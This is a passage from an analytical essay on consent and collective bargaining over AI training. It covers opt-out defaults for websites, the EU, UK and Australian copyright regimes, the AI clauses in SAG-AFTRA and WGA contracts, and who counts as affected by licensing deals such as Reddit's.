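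Large sites are more likely to opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that the 2024 audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Lawenda's own survey, from October 2026, covers more than 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Only 0.7% of the German sites opted out, but 31% did among those in the world's 10,000 most popular.

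Someone who refuses also gives up a small influence on what the model learns. Lawenda cites research by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, who found that among news sites with robots.txt files, 60% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. This unintended pattern could leave a model with worse sources. A newspaper that objects to how chatbots treat the news can withdraw its articles, but the chatbots will still answer questions about the news without them.

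Many website owners never make the choice, because the company that runs their site makes it for them. The usual evidence for the power of such defaults is "Do Defaults Save Lives?", which the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. They asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors, and anyone given a default answer could change it with a click. 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default.

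The study also compared organ donor rates in European countries. In four countries where people had to sign up as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven where people had to opt out, at least 86% counted as donors. Germany and Austria are similar in many ways, but their rates were 12% and over 99%, a gap that a difference in generosity is unlikely to explain. Actual donations differed much less, by an estimated 16%, partly because hospitals often consult families anyway. Later studies have found conflicting evidence on whether defaults raise donations at all.

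Lawenda found something similar on the web. Shoptet, whose software runs many Czech and Slovak online shops, lets owners allow AI training, refuse it or leave the question unset. Refusal is preselected, and the line "ai-train=no" appeared on nearly all of a sample of its shops between August and September 2026, apparently through one software update. Without Shoptet's line, 0.84% of Czech sites would have opted out instead of 3.82%. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, 60% to 95% of sites kept an opt-out that was on by default, while at most 2.1% switched it on where it was off by default.

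Here silence counts as refusal, and it is just as hard to interpret. A Czech shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page seems to object to AI training, while a German one who has never thought about it seems to accept, though both may have the same opinion or none. Opt-outs mostly reflect which company built a person's website, so they are a poor guide for a developer trying to learn what people want.

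### When silence is consent

Silence can still be consent under some conditions, which the political philosopher A. John Simmons set out in 1976. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and waits. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change.

The example works because it meets several conditions. The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent and that silence will give it. They have a reasonable period to object, and they know when it ends. Objecting is easy and doesn't have extremely bad consequences. Simmons used these conditions to argue against the idea, associated with John Locke, that people consent to a government just by living in its territory. Most residents never face a clear choice, and refusing would mean the great hardship of leaving the country.

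Opt-outs from AI training vary in how well they meet these conditions. The table compares the EU's exception, as it applies to an illustrator whose pictures are online, with a scheme run by Meta. In April 2025 Meta began notifying European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on adults' public posts. The notices, sent in the apps and by email, linked to an objection form. Training began on 27 May. Meta's scheme relied on data protection law instead of copyright, but it also allowed training on people's work or posts unless they opted out.

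| Condition | EU exception | Meta's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that silence counts | Usually not, since nobody has to notify her | Yes, if she read the notice |
| Has time and a clear deadline | No, crawlers may come before she has heard of the rule | Yes, about six weeks |
| Can object easily | Often on her own site, but seldom elsewhere | Yes, by filling in a form |
| Does not suffer badly for objecting | Usually, though AI search may stop showing her work | Yes, she could keep her account |

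Meta's scheme does much better, at least for account holders who read their notifications. An Instagram user who read and understood the message but did nothing has arguably consented in Simmons's sense. Someone who has no account but appears in a friend's public photographs received no message, so her silence doesn't count as consent.

The EU exception fails mainly because it doesn't ensure that owners know they can object and have time to do so. It doesn't even give them the letters and deadline that owners in the *Bartz* class had. Whether an illustrator would lose money by objecting depends on her business. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare's description of small sites having to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. An illustrator who gets half her commissions through search could reasonably feel that she can't afford to object. A signal that let her refuse training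 but still appear in search would remove much of that pressure, provided developers honoured it.

A law can be justified without the tacit consent of everyone it affects. Elected politicians approved the EU exception, and they may have been right to allow text and data mining. But then the permission comes from the legislature, and a developer would be misleading people by saying that the silent illustrator gave it.

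### The case for opt-outs

The strongest reason to let developers proceed without asking is that they cannot ask everyone. Training a general-purpose model takes billions of works, including forum posts under forgotten usernames and photographs with no name attached. If finding and asking the owner of each work cost only £1, a billion works would cost £1 billion before any owner was paid. The largest developers could perhaps afford that, but a university or a start-up could not.

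Silence is a problem for opt-ins too, because most people ignore letters from companies they have never heard of. Treating every unanswered letter as a refusal would exclude the work of many people who would have agreed. An opt-out protects owners who care enough to act and lets developers use everyone else's work. It also gives owners more control than a rule that all training is lawful. Under Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*, for instance, a novelist can't stop Anthropic from buying her book and training on it.

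The owners who are hardest to find are often the least likely to know that they can object. A photographer whose name is no longer attached to her pictures may not know where they are, let alone that a developer has used them. The difficulty of reaching her is a good reason not to require her permission, but it does little to justify treating her as having given it.

Asking is also easier than it seems when an intermediary already has the owners' contact details. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Shoptet could ask every shopkeeper the same question at the next login. This wouldn't reach anonymous forum users, but it would replace many defaults with owners' answers.

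The cost of asking permission also doesn't explain why people who stay silent should get no money. Under extended collective licensing, collecting societies in the Nordic countries have long been able to license works by people who never joined. Non-members can usually withdraw their work, and if they don't, they can claim a share of the fees. If AI developers used a similar system, dividing the money fairly would be hard, as it is for any revenue share, but people who stayed silent could at least be paid for their work.

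If a default is unavoidable, it should probably match what most people choose when asked directly. By that test, Johnson and Goldstein's experiment supports an opt-out for organ donation, since 79% chose to donate when there was no default. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI training. A regulator could get it fairly cheaply by asking random samples of illustrators, forum users and shopkeepers to choose without a preselected answer. If their answers differed, as they might well, a single default for everything online would be hard to defend.

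### Europe, Britain and Australia

In Europe the opt-out is law, but it is unclear exactly how to use it. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes several competing formats with different vocabularies. The European Commission consulted on these formats between December 2025 and January 2026. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* explains that the Commission planned to publish a list of formats that developers had generally agreed to respect. Lawenda notes that no list had appeared by October 2026.

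Courts have not settled the matter either. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a large set of links to captioned images, after it copied one of his pictures from an agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated copying. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that such wording might count as machine-readable, since software can now read it. In December 2025 the appeal court called the point disputed. It was willing to treat the agency's reservation as the photographer's own, which may matter for platforms that opt out on their users' behalf. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 but had not ruled by October. The EU's highest court was still considering whether Article 4 applies to training language models.

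Britain considered copying the EU and decided against it, at least for now. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out exception as its preferred option and invited comments. Of 11,520 responses, 3% supported it, 81% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 10% preferred no change. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters, so the figures show how strongly organised creators opposed the plan but not what the average website owner thinks.

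UK Music objected that consent "must be obtained, never assumed". Respondents who sent one template letter predicted that small creators would be the least likely to opt out and the most exposed to competition from AI. Several AI developers disliked the plan because they feared that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless. The surveys of websites suggest that both predictions were partly right. Most small sites would probably do nothing, while the large sites with the most sought-after text would refuse and ask for payment. That would be bad for independent illustrators and start-ups, but tolerable for newspapers and for developers rich enough to pay them.

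In March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out and would gather more evidence before changing the law. Developers therefore still need permission to copy works for commercial training in Britain, but most large models come from other countries. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a court held that offering a model trained abroad did not infringe copyright where the model contained no copies of the works. That ruling is under appeal. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice on transparency. On 13 October the committee chair, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to the minister that the government had not yet said what regulation it intended (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

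Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception. Dundas Lawyers' *Federal Gov rules out copyright text and data mining exception for AI* quotes the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, as saying on 26 October 2025 that the government had "no plans to weaken" copyright protections. The government turned to licensing instead, and MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* lists three possibilities: voluntary deals, licences through a collecting society, and a licence created by statute.

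A statutory licence would normally let developers use a work without asking, as long as they paid a set fee. This is a liability rule in Calabresi and Melamed's sense. An Australian illustrator who never heard of the licence could still be owed money, but one who objected to AI training on principle might have no way to refuse. The EU's rule instead lets an illustrator refuse, but gives her nothing if she stays silent.

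## Collective agreements: bargaining through elected representatives

Screen actors can object to AI training through their union, while illustrators usually have to object alone. Unions are the best case for premise 2, that the people who bargain speak for the people affected. Union members elect their leaders, who negotiate for them and put the result to a vote. In *Bartz*, by contrast, a judge let three authors act for owners who had never chosen them.

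American actors and writers have bargained over AI in unusual detail. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, represents about 160,000 performers and media workers. It negotiates film and television contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which acts for the major studios and streaming services.

### How the union gets its instructions

SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) describes how the union prepared for its latest film and television contract. Members raised concerns at meetings in 2025, which produced "a very long list of proposals". The union's president, Sean Astin, and a negotiating committee took the proposals to the studios. The two sides announced a deal on 2 May 2026, the union's board approved it, and members ratified it on 4 June.

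A collective agreement also binds workers who never joined the union, so American labour law imposes a duty of fair representation. The union may not discriminate against anyone in the group or treat them arbitrarily or dishonestly. Workers can sue a union that breaks this duty, and members can also vote out its leaders.

The law also limits what a union can insist on discussing. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but may refuse to bargain over other lawful subjects. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written after the 2023 contract, explains that AI raises issues of both kinds and that the line between them is unclear. A union can demand talks about scanning actors, but probably not about how a studio's chatbot should answer a lonely teenager, and its members didn't elect it to decide that.

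### Copies of real performers

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a digital replica as a digitally created copy of a performer's voice or likeness. The basic rules date from the 2023 contract, which ended a four-month strike. A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent, signed separately from the rest of the contract. The producer must also give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and ask for consent again before using the replica in a different way.

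An actor can refuse, but the union concedes in its *FAQs* that the producer can then hire somebody else. That was also true before 2023, and the contract mainly ensures that actors know about the scan before they take the job. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but a background actor who needs the income faces a choice more like that of a small website, which has to accept AI crawlers or become harder to find.

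The 2026 contract closes several gaps in these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage, so the contract's protections also cover replicas made without a scan. The 2023 contract let producers alter a performance without fresh consent if they stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". In the 2026 contract, "scripted" refers only to a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene, so a producer can't write a new script afterwards to justify a change.

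A producer that uses a replica someone else created, such as one an actor already had, must pay at least a live performer's daily rate. It must also pay residuals, the fees performers earn when a production is reused, wherever a live performance would have earned them. From July 2027, new productions will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. Producers must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, though they don't have to volunteer it.

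Another change protects the union's bargaining power. Under the 2023 rules, a producer could use an actor's replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to that use beforehand. The new contract forbids this wherever the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, studios could use the actors' replicas to keep filming and wait out a strike.

A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing. The commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with advertisers' representatives has a similar rule for buyers. These terms are practical because a replica is a copy of one known person, whose consent can be a condition of every sale. It would be much harder to attach such conditions to the small influence that one actor's films have on a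 general video model.

The commercials contract also makes buyers acknowledge a union rule that forbids members to let their replicas perform in non-union productions of a kind the union's agreements cover. A member might want the money, but if enough members accepted such work, producers would have less reason to sign with the union. Collective bargaining sometimes limits what individuals can consent to so that the group is better able to refuse.

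### Invented performers

The contract defines a "Synthetic" as a character made with generative AI that gives the clear impression of being a real performer, when no performer has been hired for the role. The term excludes characters that are recognisable as an identifiable performer or voiced by a human. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose launch in 2025 angered many actors.

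In 2023 the studios agreed only to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. The union's *FAQs* point out that without this clause the studios could have used one without asking anybody. Some members wanted much more. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* describes the actor Justine Bateman, who had advised the union on AI, as taking a hardline approach before the 2023 vote. She opposed the contract largely because it allowed synthetic performers at all.

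Under the 2026 contract, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or programme. The union can take a producer to arbitration for breaking these commitments, even though they are worded less strictly than a ban. The arbitrator can award more than a human performer would have earned in the role. If awards were limited to that amount, a producer could break the commitments and be no worse off than if it had hired a person.

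The producer also has to show that the synthetic performer is better for the purpose than a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that this narrows the exception considerably, since the two technologies can do much the same things. For instance, if a stunt is too dangerous for any human, a producer could still use the replica of a stunt performer, who would have to consent and be paid.

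People in the industry had expected the union to ask for a "Tilly tax", which would have put an amount equal to a human performer's earnings into a fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios rejected the idea because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union instead got a procedure of notice, bargaining and possible arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and believes the delay and uncertainty will themselves discourage producers from using synthetic performers.

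### A price instead of a standard

Advertisers had accepted something close to a Tilly tax a year earlier. According to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, the law firm that led the advertisers' side, an advertiser that uses a replica in place of a live performance pays 1.5 times the normal session fee for each commercial, plus the usual fees for showing it. The extra half fee is a modest deterrent, because the advertiser may save more than that on travel and studio time.

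The advertiser also owes 1.5 session fees, plus pension and health contributions, for a synthetic performer who appears with at least one human actor in a leading on-camera part. But if every performer in the commercial is synthetic, the advertiser and the union only have to negotiate in good faith over a contribution, "if any". An advertiser might therefore owe nothing for replacing both actors in a two-person commercial, even though it would owe a fixed sum for replacing one. The union presumably had less leverage over commercials that employ none of its members.

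In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, replicas are under a property rule with a minimum price, because the performer can refuse. Synthetic performers in mixed commercials are under a liability rule, because the advertiser has to pay but doesn't need anyone's permission. A set price is predictable and easy to enforce, but a rich advertiser can pay it and ignore any objection. Under the film contract, a producer has to give reasons, but it is unclear which reasons are good enough.

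The commercials contract is also stronger on AI training. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the contract's gains, nobody may use performers' data to train AI without their consent. The film and television contract has no such rule, but it requires a studio that sells a licence to train a publicly available AI system on its productions to tell the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal.

The Writers Guild of America obtained almost the same term on AI training in 2026. Under the clause in its *2026 MBA MOA*, the studio must give notice and discuss "remuneration, if any", but writers can't veto the licence. OnLabor's *April 26, 2026* (2026) calls the term "licensing requirements", which makes it sound stronger than it is. The guild's 2023 contract, also the result of a long strike, had already established that AI can't be credited as a writer, that studios can't make writers use it,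 and that studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer. The guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* confirms that these protections continue.

Even the duty to give notice applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses it for a public, commercial system. A studio doesn't have to give notice if it trains its own private model on its scripts, and Amazon's film studio apparently wouldn't have to if it supplied scripts to Amazon's AI division. The guild can still request information under its general labour-law rights, and the contract requires studios to meet with it at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use AI.

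The Directors Guild of America (2026) instead renewed a rule that a person must do its members' work, and won directors control over AI-generated footage. Actors, writers and directors work on the same films for the same studios, yet each group asked for protection of its own job. A developer trying to learn what creative workers want would therefore find several answers.

### How a vague standard gets its content

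The film contract doesn't define "significant additional value". If a producer and the union disagree about what it means, the decision goes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept, often from a list in the contract. The arbitrator hears both sides, reads the disputed words in light of the whole contract, the negotiations and past practice, and usually gives written reasons. Since a group of Supreme Court decisions in 1960, American courts have generally enforced arbitrators' rulings if the arbitrator was interpreting the contract, even when a judge would have read it differently. Later arbitrators don't have to follow earlier rulings but often do, especially in disputes between the same parties.

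Arbitrators have made vague standards more specific before. Many union contracts allow an employer to dismiss workers only for "just cause" but don't define the phrase. In 1966 the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty wrote seven questions summarising what it had come to mean. They included whether the worker had fair warning, whether the employer investigated properly before deciding, whether it treated other workers the same way, and whether the punishment fitted the offence. Arbitrators still disagree about how strictly to apply Daugherty's test, but employers today know far more about what "just cause" requires than they could learn from the phrase alone.

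The meaning of "significant additional value" could develop in the same way. Suppose a producer wants a synthetic performer to play a computer-generated pop star whose fans discover that she isn't real. An arbitrator might accept that an artificial face adds something that no replica could. Another producer might want a synthetic shopkeeper because it is cheaper than an actor, and argue that the savings would pay for better scenes elsewhere. The union would reply that under a contract "strongly favoring human performances", the ordinary cost of hiring a human can't be a reason not to hire one. The union has the better argument, but a ruling would settle the point more firmly than either side's opinion. After a dozen such rulings, producers could predict how most cases would be decided.

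Until an arbitrator rules on a contract's wording, the two sides can sign it while understanding it differently. In its *FAQs*, the union is confident that an arbitrator would read "reasonably specific description" as "specific description", though producers may have agreed to the phrase because it included "reasonably". The *FAQs* also describe old contracts in which actors gave away rights to their "simulated likeness" in the small print. The union considered such language void, but no arbitration decision had confirmed this.

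A written principle for an AI model is vague in much the same way. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec contain broad terms that a model has to apply to requests their writers did not foresee. In both settings, decisions in particular cases settle what the wording leaves open, so agreement on a principle's wording may hide disagreement about what a model should do.

But arbitration has safeguards that a model lacks when it interprets a principle. The union and the producer each argue their case to someone who works for neither, and the losing side can read the reasons for the decision. A model may apply a principle thousands of times an hour with nobody arguing the other side, and the developer that wrote the principle usually also judges whether the model's interpretation is correct. Arbitration is too slow to check every answer, but a panel that both sides trusted could rule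 on a sample of disputed ones.

The parties can also rewrite a term that causes trouble, as they did with "scripted". Such revisions will now be less frequent, because the new contract lasts four years instead of the usual three. The studios asked for the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA agreed once the studios had made it worthwhile. The AI terms run until June 2030, by which time the technology may be very different. An open-ended standard suits a changing technology better than a detailed list of permitted uses. The entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman told TheWrap that it lets the two sides discuss AI "in real time on real projects".

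### What the vote shows

SAG-AFTRA's members approved the 2026 contract with 91.42% of the vote, but only 19.25% of those eligible returned a ballot, so about 17.6% of eligible members voted for it. Turnout was twice as high in 2023, when the strike had just ended and AI was a fiercely disputed part of the deal.

| Share of eligible members | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 29.9% | 17.6% |
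| Voted no | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Did not vote | 61.9% | 80.8% |

The share of members who voted against the 2026 contract fell even more sharply than the share who voted for it, so the lower turnout is not good evidence of a weaker mandate. A member who strongly disliked the deal had more reason to vote than one who was content and expected it to pass. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* called ratification "widely expected" after "drama-free negotiations". It is possible but unlikely that a majority of eligible members opposed the contract, because about 60% of the non-voters would have had to be against it without voting no.

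Low turnout is therefore weak evidence of opposition and no evidence of support. Union members who didn't vote were better informed than the owners of most websites that never opted out, because they received a ballot with a deadline and could discuss the deal with colleagues. Their silence suggests that they were willing to let the others decide. This is enough for a union to govern itself, but a developer shouldn't describe the AI terms as what 91% of actors want.

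Even the yes votes reveal little about members' views on the AI clauses, because members could only accept or reject the whole contract. The contract also included raises of 3% a year, a plan to merge two pension funds and more money for health care. An actor close to retirement might have voted yes because of the pension plan and never read the AI clauses. A yes vote shows only that the member preferred the contract to rejecting it, which would have meant more negotiation and perhaps another strike.

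The writers' votes have the same problem. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% approved the 2023 contract. The Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports 90.38% approval for the 2026 contract, with 4,282 votes for and 456 against. According to OnLabor, the guild represents more than 10,000 screenwriters, so fewer than half voted. Opposition grew between the two contracts even though the AI terms became slightly stronger. But the 2026 deal also raised writers' health insurance premiums and made it harder to qualify for coverage, which could easily explain the extra no votes.

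A strike is stronger evidence of what members care about than a vote on a package, because strikers give up income. SAG-AFTRA's video game performers stopped work for almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025, mainly to get better terms on AI, although some of them must have disagreed with the strike.

A union could find out more with little effort by asking members to rank the clauses when they vote. The rankings would help its negotiators next time, but the studios would also learn which clauses members would give up most easily.

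### When a developer is at the table

These contracts rarely bind the developer, which is their main limit as a model for alignment. Even if a studio promises not to cast a synthetic performer, the video model's other customers can still generate them. The union's *FAQs* give its inability to control companies it doesn't bargain with as a reason for not seeking a complete ban on AI.

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements directly with AI companies. In January 2024 it signed one with Replica Studios, which made AI voices for video games. The company had to get performers' consent to copy their voices, and performers could refuse to have the copies used in new works. The union's announcement said affected voice actors had approved the deal, but several prominent ones, including Steve Blum, replied that nobody they knew had been asked. Even an elected union can lose touch with the members a deal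 affects, particularly if it doesn't hold a vote.

Later that year the union reached an agreement with Ethovox, a company founded by voice actors, on building a general voice model from members' recordings. Performers would receive a fee for the recording session and a share of revenue for as long as the model was in use. The agreement came much closer than the studio contracts to bargaining over how a model is made, though it still concerned consent and pay for a single product.

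The union has also influenced a much larger developer. After OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also repeated its policy that people must opt in before Sora may use their voice or likeness, and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

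OpenAI's policy also protected people outside the union, which a studio contract seldom does. But the agreement was a joint statement. Members didn't vote on it, and no arbitrator could decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The union couldn't threaten to strike, since OpenAI didn't employ its members to make the videos. But it had a famous member, public sympathy and a bill in Congress on digital replicas, which OpenAI said it supported. A group without these advantages would have had more trouble getting a reply.

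In December 2023 Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, reached an agreement on AI with the union that represents about 300 video game testers at its subsidiary ZeniMax. Microsoft promised to apply its six published AI principles, which include fairness and accountability, to the testers' work. It must also tell the union when AI might affect that work, and bargain if asked. The agreement made a developer's own statement of values part of a bargained commitment to its workers. But the workers didn't write the principles, and the agreement doesn't cover how Microsoft's chatbot responds to the public.

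That same month, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, announced a partnership under which the company would share information about AI and consider workers' views when developing it. This let unions give a developer input at the design stage, but Microsoft's promise to consider that input is much weaker than a contract term.

Data workers, who label training examples and rate models' answers, could in theory bargain over a model's behaviour more directly than actors can, because their judgements help to shape it. But most of them work for contractors, which makes it hard to bring the developer into negotiations, and they can lose any better terms they win if the developer chooses another supplier. In January 2023, after a campaign by the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rated Google's search results for the contractor Appen got a raise to at least $14 an hour.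 Some had been earning $10. The raise came without a collective agreement, and Google ended its contract with Appen a year later.

In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 workers who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union. Separately, a Kenyan court sent Meta and one of its contractors, Sama, into mediation with 184 moderators who were suing over their dismissal. The talks collapsed that October. The moderators complained mainly about lost jobs, low pay and poor psychological care after viewing violent material. A union would naturally put these complaints ahead of the wording of a rating guideline.

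## People affected who are not parties

If the workers in Nairobi had won a union contract, nobody in the negotiations would have represented the people whose posts they removed or the people who now use ChatGPT. Even a union that represents its members perfectly leaves out other people its agreements affect. Premise 2 holds only if the people who bargain represent the people affected, so testing it requires deciding who counts as affected.

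### Who should have a say

In practice, developers negotiate with people who hold legal rights the developers need. This test for who gets to negotiate is fairly clear, since the law has usually settled who owns a book or a recording. But it works only if the law has already given rights to everyone who ought to have a say.

Political theorists have a broader test, the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law that everyone must approve what affects everyone. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments in 1970, and other theorists have since extended it to companies and charities.

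The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. According to a 2021 summary of "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives", the political philosopher Robert Goodin used a fishing quota in 2007 to illustrate the difference between being bound by a decision and being affected by it. The quota binds only a country's own fishermen, but it also affects foreign fishermen.

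The table applies the three tests to Warner's agreement with Suno.

| Person or company | Holds a right Suno may need | Has interests at stake | Is subject to the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singer who owns her recordings and has no link to Warner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paying Suno customer | No | Yes | Yes, through the download limit |
| Session guitarist who loses work to Suno | Usually not | Yes | No |
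| Start-up building a rival music generator | No | Yes | No |

Of these five, only Warner took part in the talks. The all-subjected principle would add the customer, though her claim is fairly weak because she can cancel her subscription. A job applicant screened by an employer's AI has a stronger claim because she can't choose another way to be judged. Only the all-affected principle would include the guitarist.

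### When almost everyone is affected

The standard objection to the all-affected principle is that it includes nearly everyone. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle available, but worried about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Dahl also saw that each decision might need a different electorate, and that people who paid more tax might claim more votes.

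Goodin accepts that the principle includes nearly everyone. He argues that limiting the vote to people whom a decision actually affects would be circular, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. For example, a licence for training a model may hurt translators, but only if the parties sign it. So the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible outcome would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) concludes that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything. He thinks including people with no stake in a question does no harm, because if they vote purely on their interests, they will vote at random and not change the result.

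In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin proposes a practical alternative: a higher level of government with limited powers would handle matters that cross borders, while local voters would still decide local matters. According to the 2021 summary, he also suggested that international law could let people claim compensation for decisions in which they had no vote. He adds that switching to the all-subjected principle wouldn't shrink the electorate much, because states also apply some laws to foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting their currency.

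Goodin's argument that extra voters are harmless doesn't work for bargains, because any party to a bargain can block it by refusing to sign. Suppose each party independently has a 1% chance of refusing. A deal that needs ten signatures succeeds about 90% of the time, one that needs a hundred succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that needs a thousand almost never does. Requiring a signature from everyone an AI system affects would therefore make agreement practically impossible.

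People can have influence without a veto. Fung and Gray count a right to speak at a hearing as influence, along with a rule that decision-makers must review how their choices affect absent people. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, narrows the group to be included to people whose essential interests in self-development and self-determination are affected. A translator whose career is ending would probably qualify, but a listener who finds her playlists duller would not.

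### A bargain with a hidden loser

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from training a translation model on publishers' books, and the publishers would lose $20 million. They agree on a price of $60 million, which leaves each side $40 million ahead. But the model also costs 90,000 freelance translators $1,000 each in lost work, or $90 million in all. The translators own none of the books, so nobody invites them to the talks. The two parties gain $80 million in total, but the deal causes a net loss of $10 million once the translators' losses are counted.

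In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that private bargaining can deal with such harms. If everyone knows who holds which rights and negotiating costs nothing, people will reach the outcome with the greatest total value, whoever holds the rights at the start.

This works if the translators take part in the bargaining. The model then goes untrained whether or not they can veto the training. If they could, the developer would have to pay them at least $90 million and the publishers at least $20 million, which is more than the model is worth to it. If they couldn't, they could pay the developer and the publishers to drop the plan. Those two would want at least the $80 million they stood to gain between them, and the translators would pay up to $90 million.

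If the translators are absent, neither party has a reason to consider their $90 million loss. Joining the negotiation would also be difficult. Buying off the other two parties would cost at least $889 per translator, which leaves $111 each to pay for finding 90,000 people, persuading them and collecting their money. Each translator would also do better by letting the others pay, since she would keep her work anyway. Coase knew that negotiating is rarely free, and much of his article is about what the law should do when it isn't. Even if the translators succeeded, they would have paid almost as much to keep their work as they stood to lose without it.

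The total loss is $10 million only if nobody else gains. But customers would keep much of what the translators lost in fees, because they would spend less on translation. If customers gained $30 million, the deal would produce a total gain of $20 million. The developer and the publishers would sign the same contract in both cases, so nobody can tell from their agreement whether the model is good for people as a whole.

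A vote could take the translators' losses into account. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the more a decision affects a person, the more her vote should count. If votes were proportional to the dollars at stake and customers had no votes, the translators would defeat the deal by 90 to 80. But Goodin warns that people will exaggerate their stakes if this gets them more votes. He defends equal votes in ordinary elections because a government decides so many matters that people's stakes roughly even out. He doubts that they would even out for a body with a single task, such as a water board. A licensing deal is narrower still, and translators who lose from this one have no reason to expect the next to make up for their losses.

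### People with nothing to sell

Before listing its shares in 2024, the discussion site Reddit told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Google was reportedly paying about $60 million a year. Reddit's users had written the posts, but they had no part in the talks and no share of the fees. They own what they write, but to open an account they must give Reddit a permanent, free licence that it can pass on to others, so a developer can get their posts from Reddit without negotiating with them.

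Reddit can fairly reply that licensing helps to pay for the free service its users get. But a user who described her illness on a patients' forum in 2015 wasn't thinking about chatbots, and she may have strong views about how a chatbot should use her story. Reddit has little reason to bargain for what she wants. Users who protest can achieve very little. When Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their answers. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

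*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people should have a say in how AI is governed, partly because they produce the data. That argument would help Reddit's users, but it does less for people whose work an AI product replaces, because some of them contributed nothing to its training. In 2023 the economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT launched, freelancers on Upwork in the kinds of writing most exposed to it got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The *Bartz* settlement owed nothing to a copywriter who had never published a book, even if her clients now use Claude instead of hiring her.

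For such people, *The Right to AI* makes a different argument, that the public should have input into decisions that affect it. It mentions loans and university admissions, where AI can affect people who never supplied data or chose to use the system.

Police use predictive policing software to forecast where crime will occur. LaCroix explains that developers can't train it on crimes that haven't happened yet, so they use records of past arrests, which depend heavily on where officers were already patrolling. The predictions lead police to send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, those officers make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the predictions. LaCroix notes that the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system. A police force and a software company could freely agree on what the system should predict, and the company could build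 exactly that, without involving the residents under extra surveillance.

### People with a right but no means to press it

Many musicians have legal rights against AI developers, but suing individually would cost them more than they could win. Writers whose books were unregistered had the same problem in *Bartz*. Some musicians have therefore turned to class actions.

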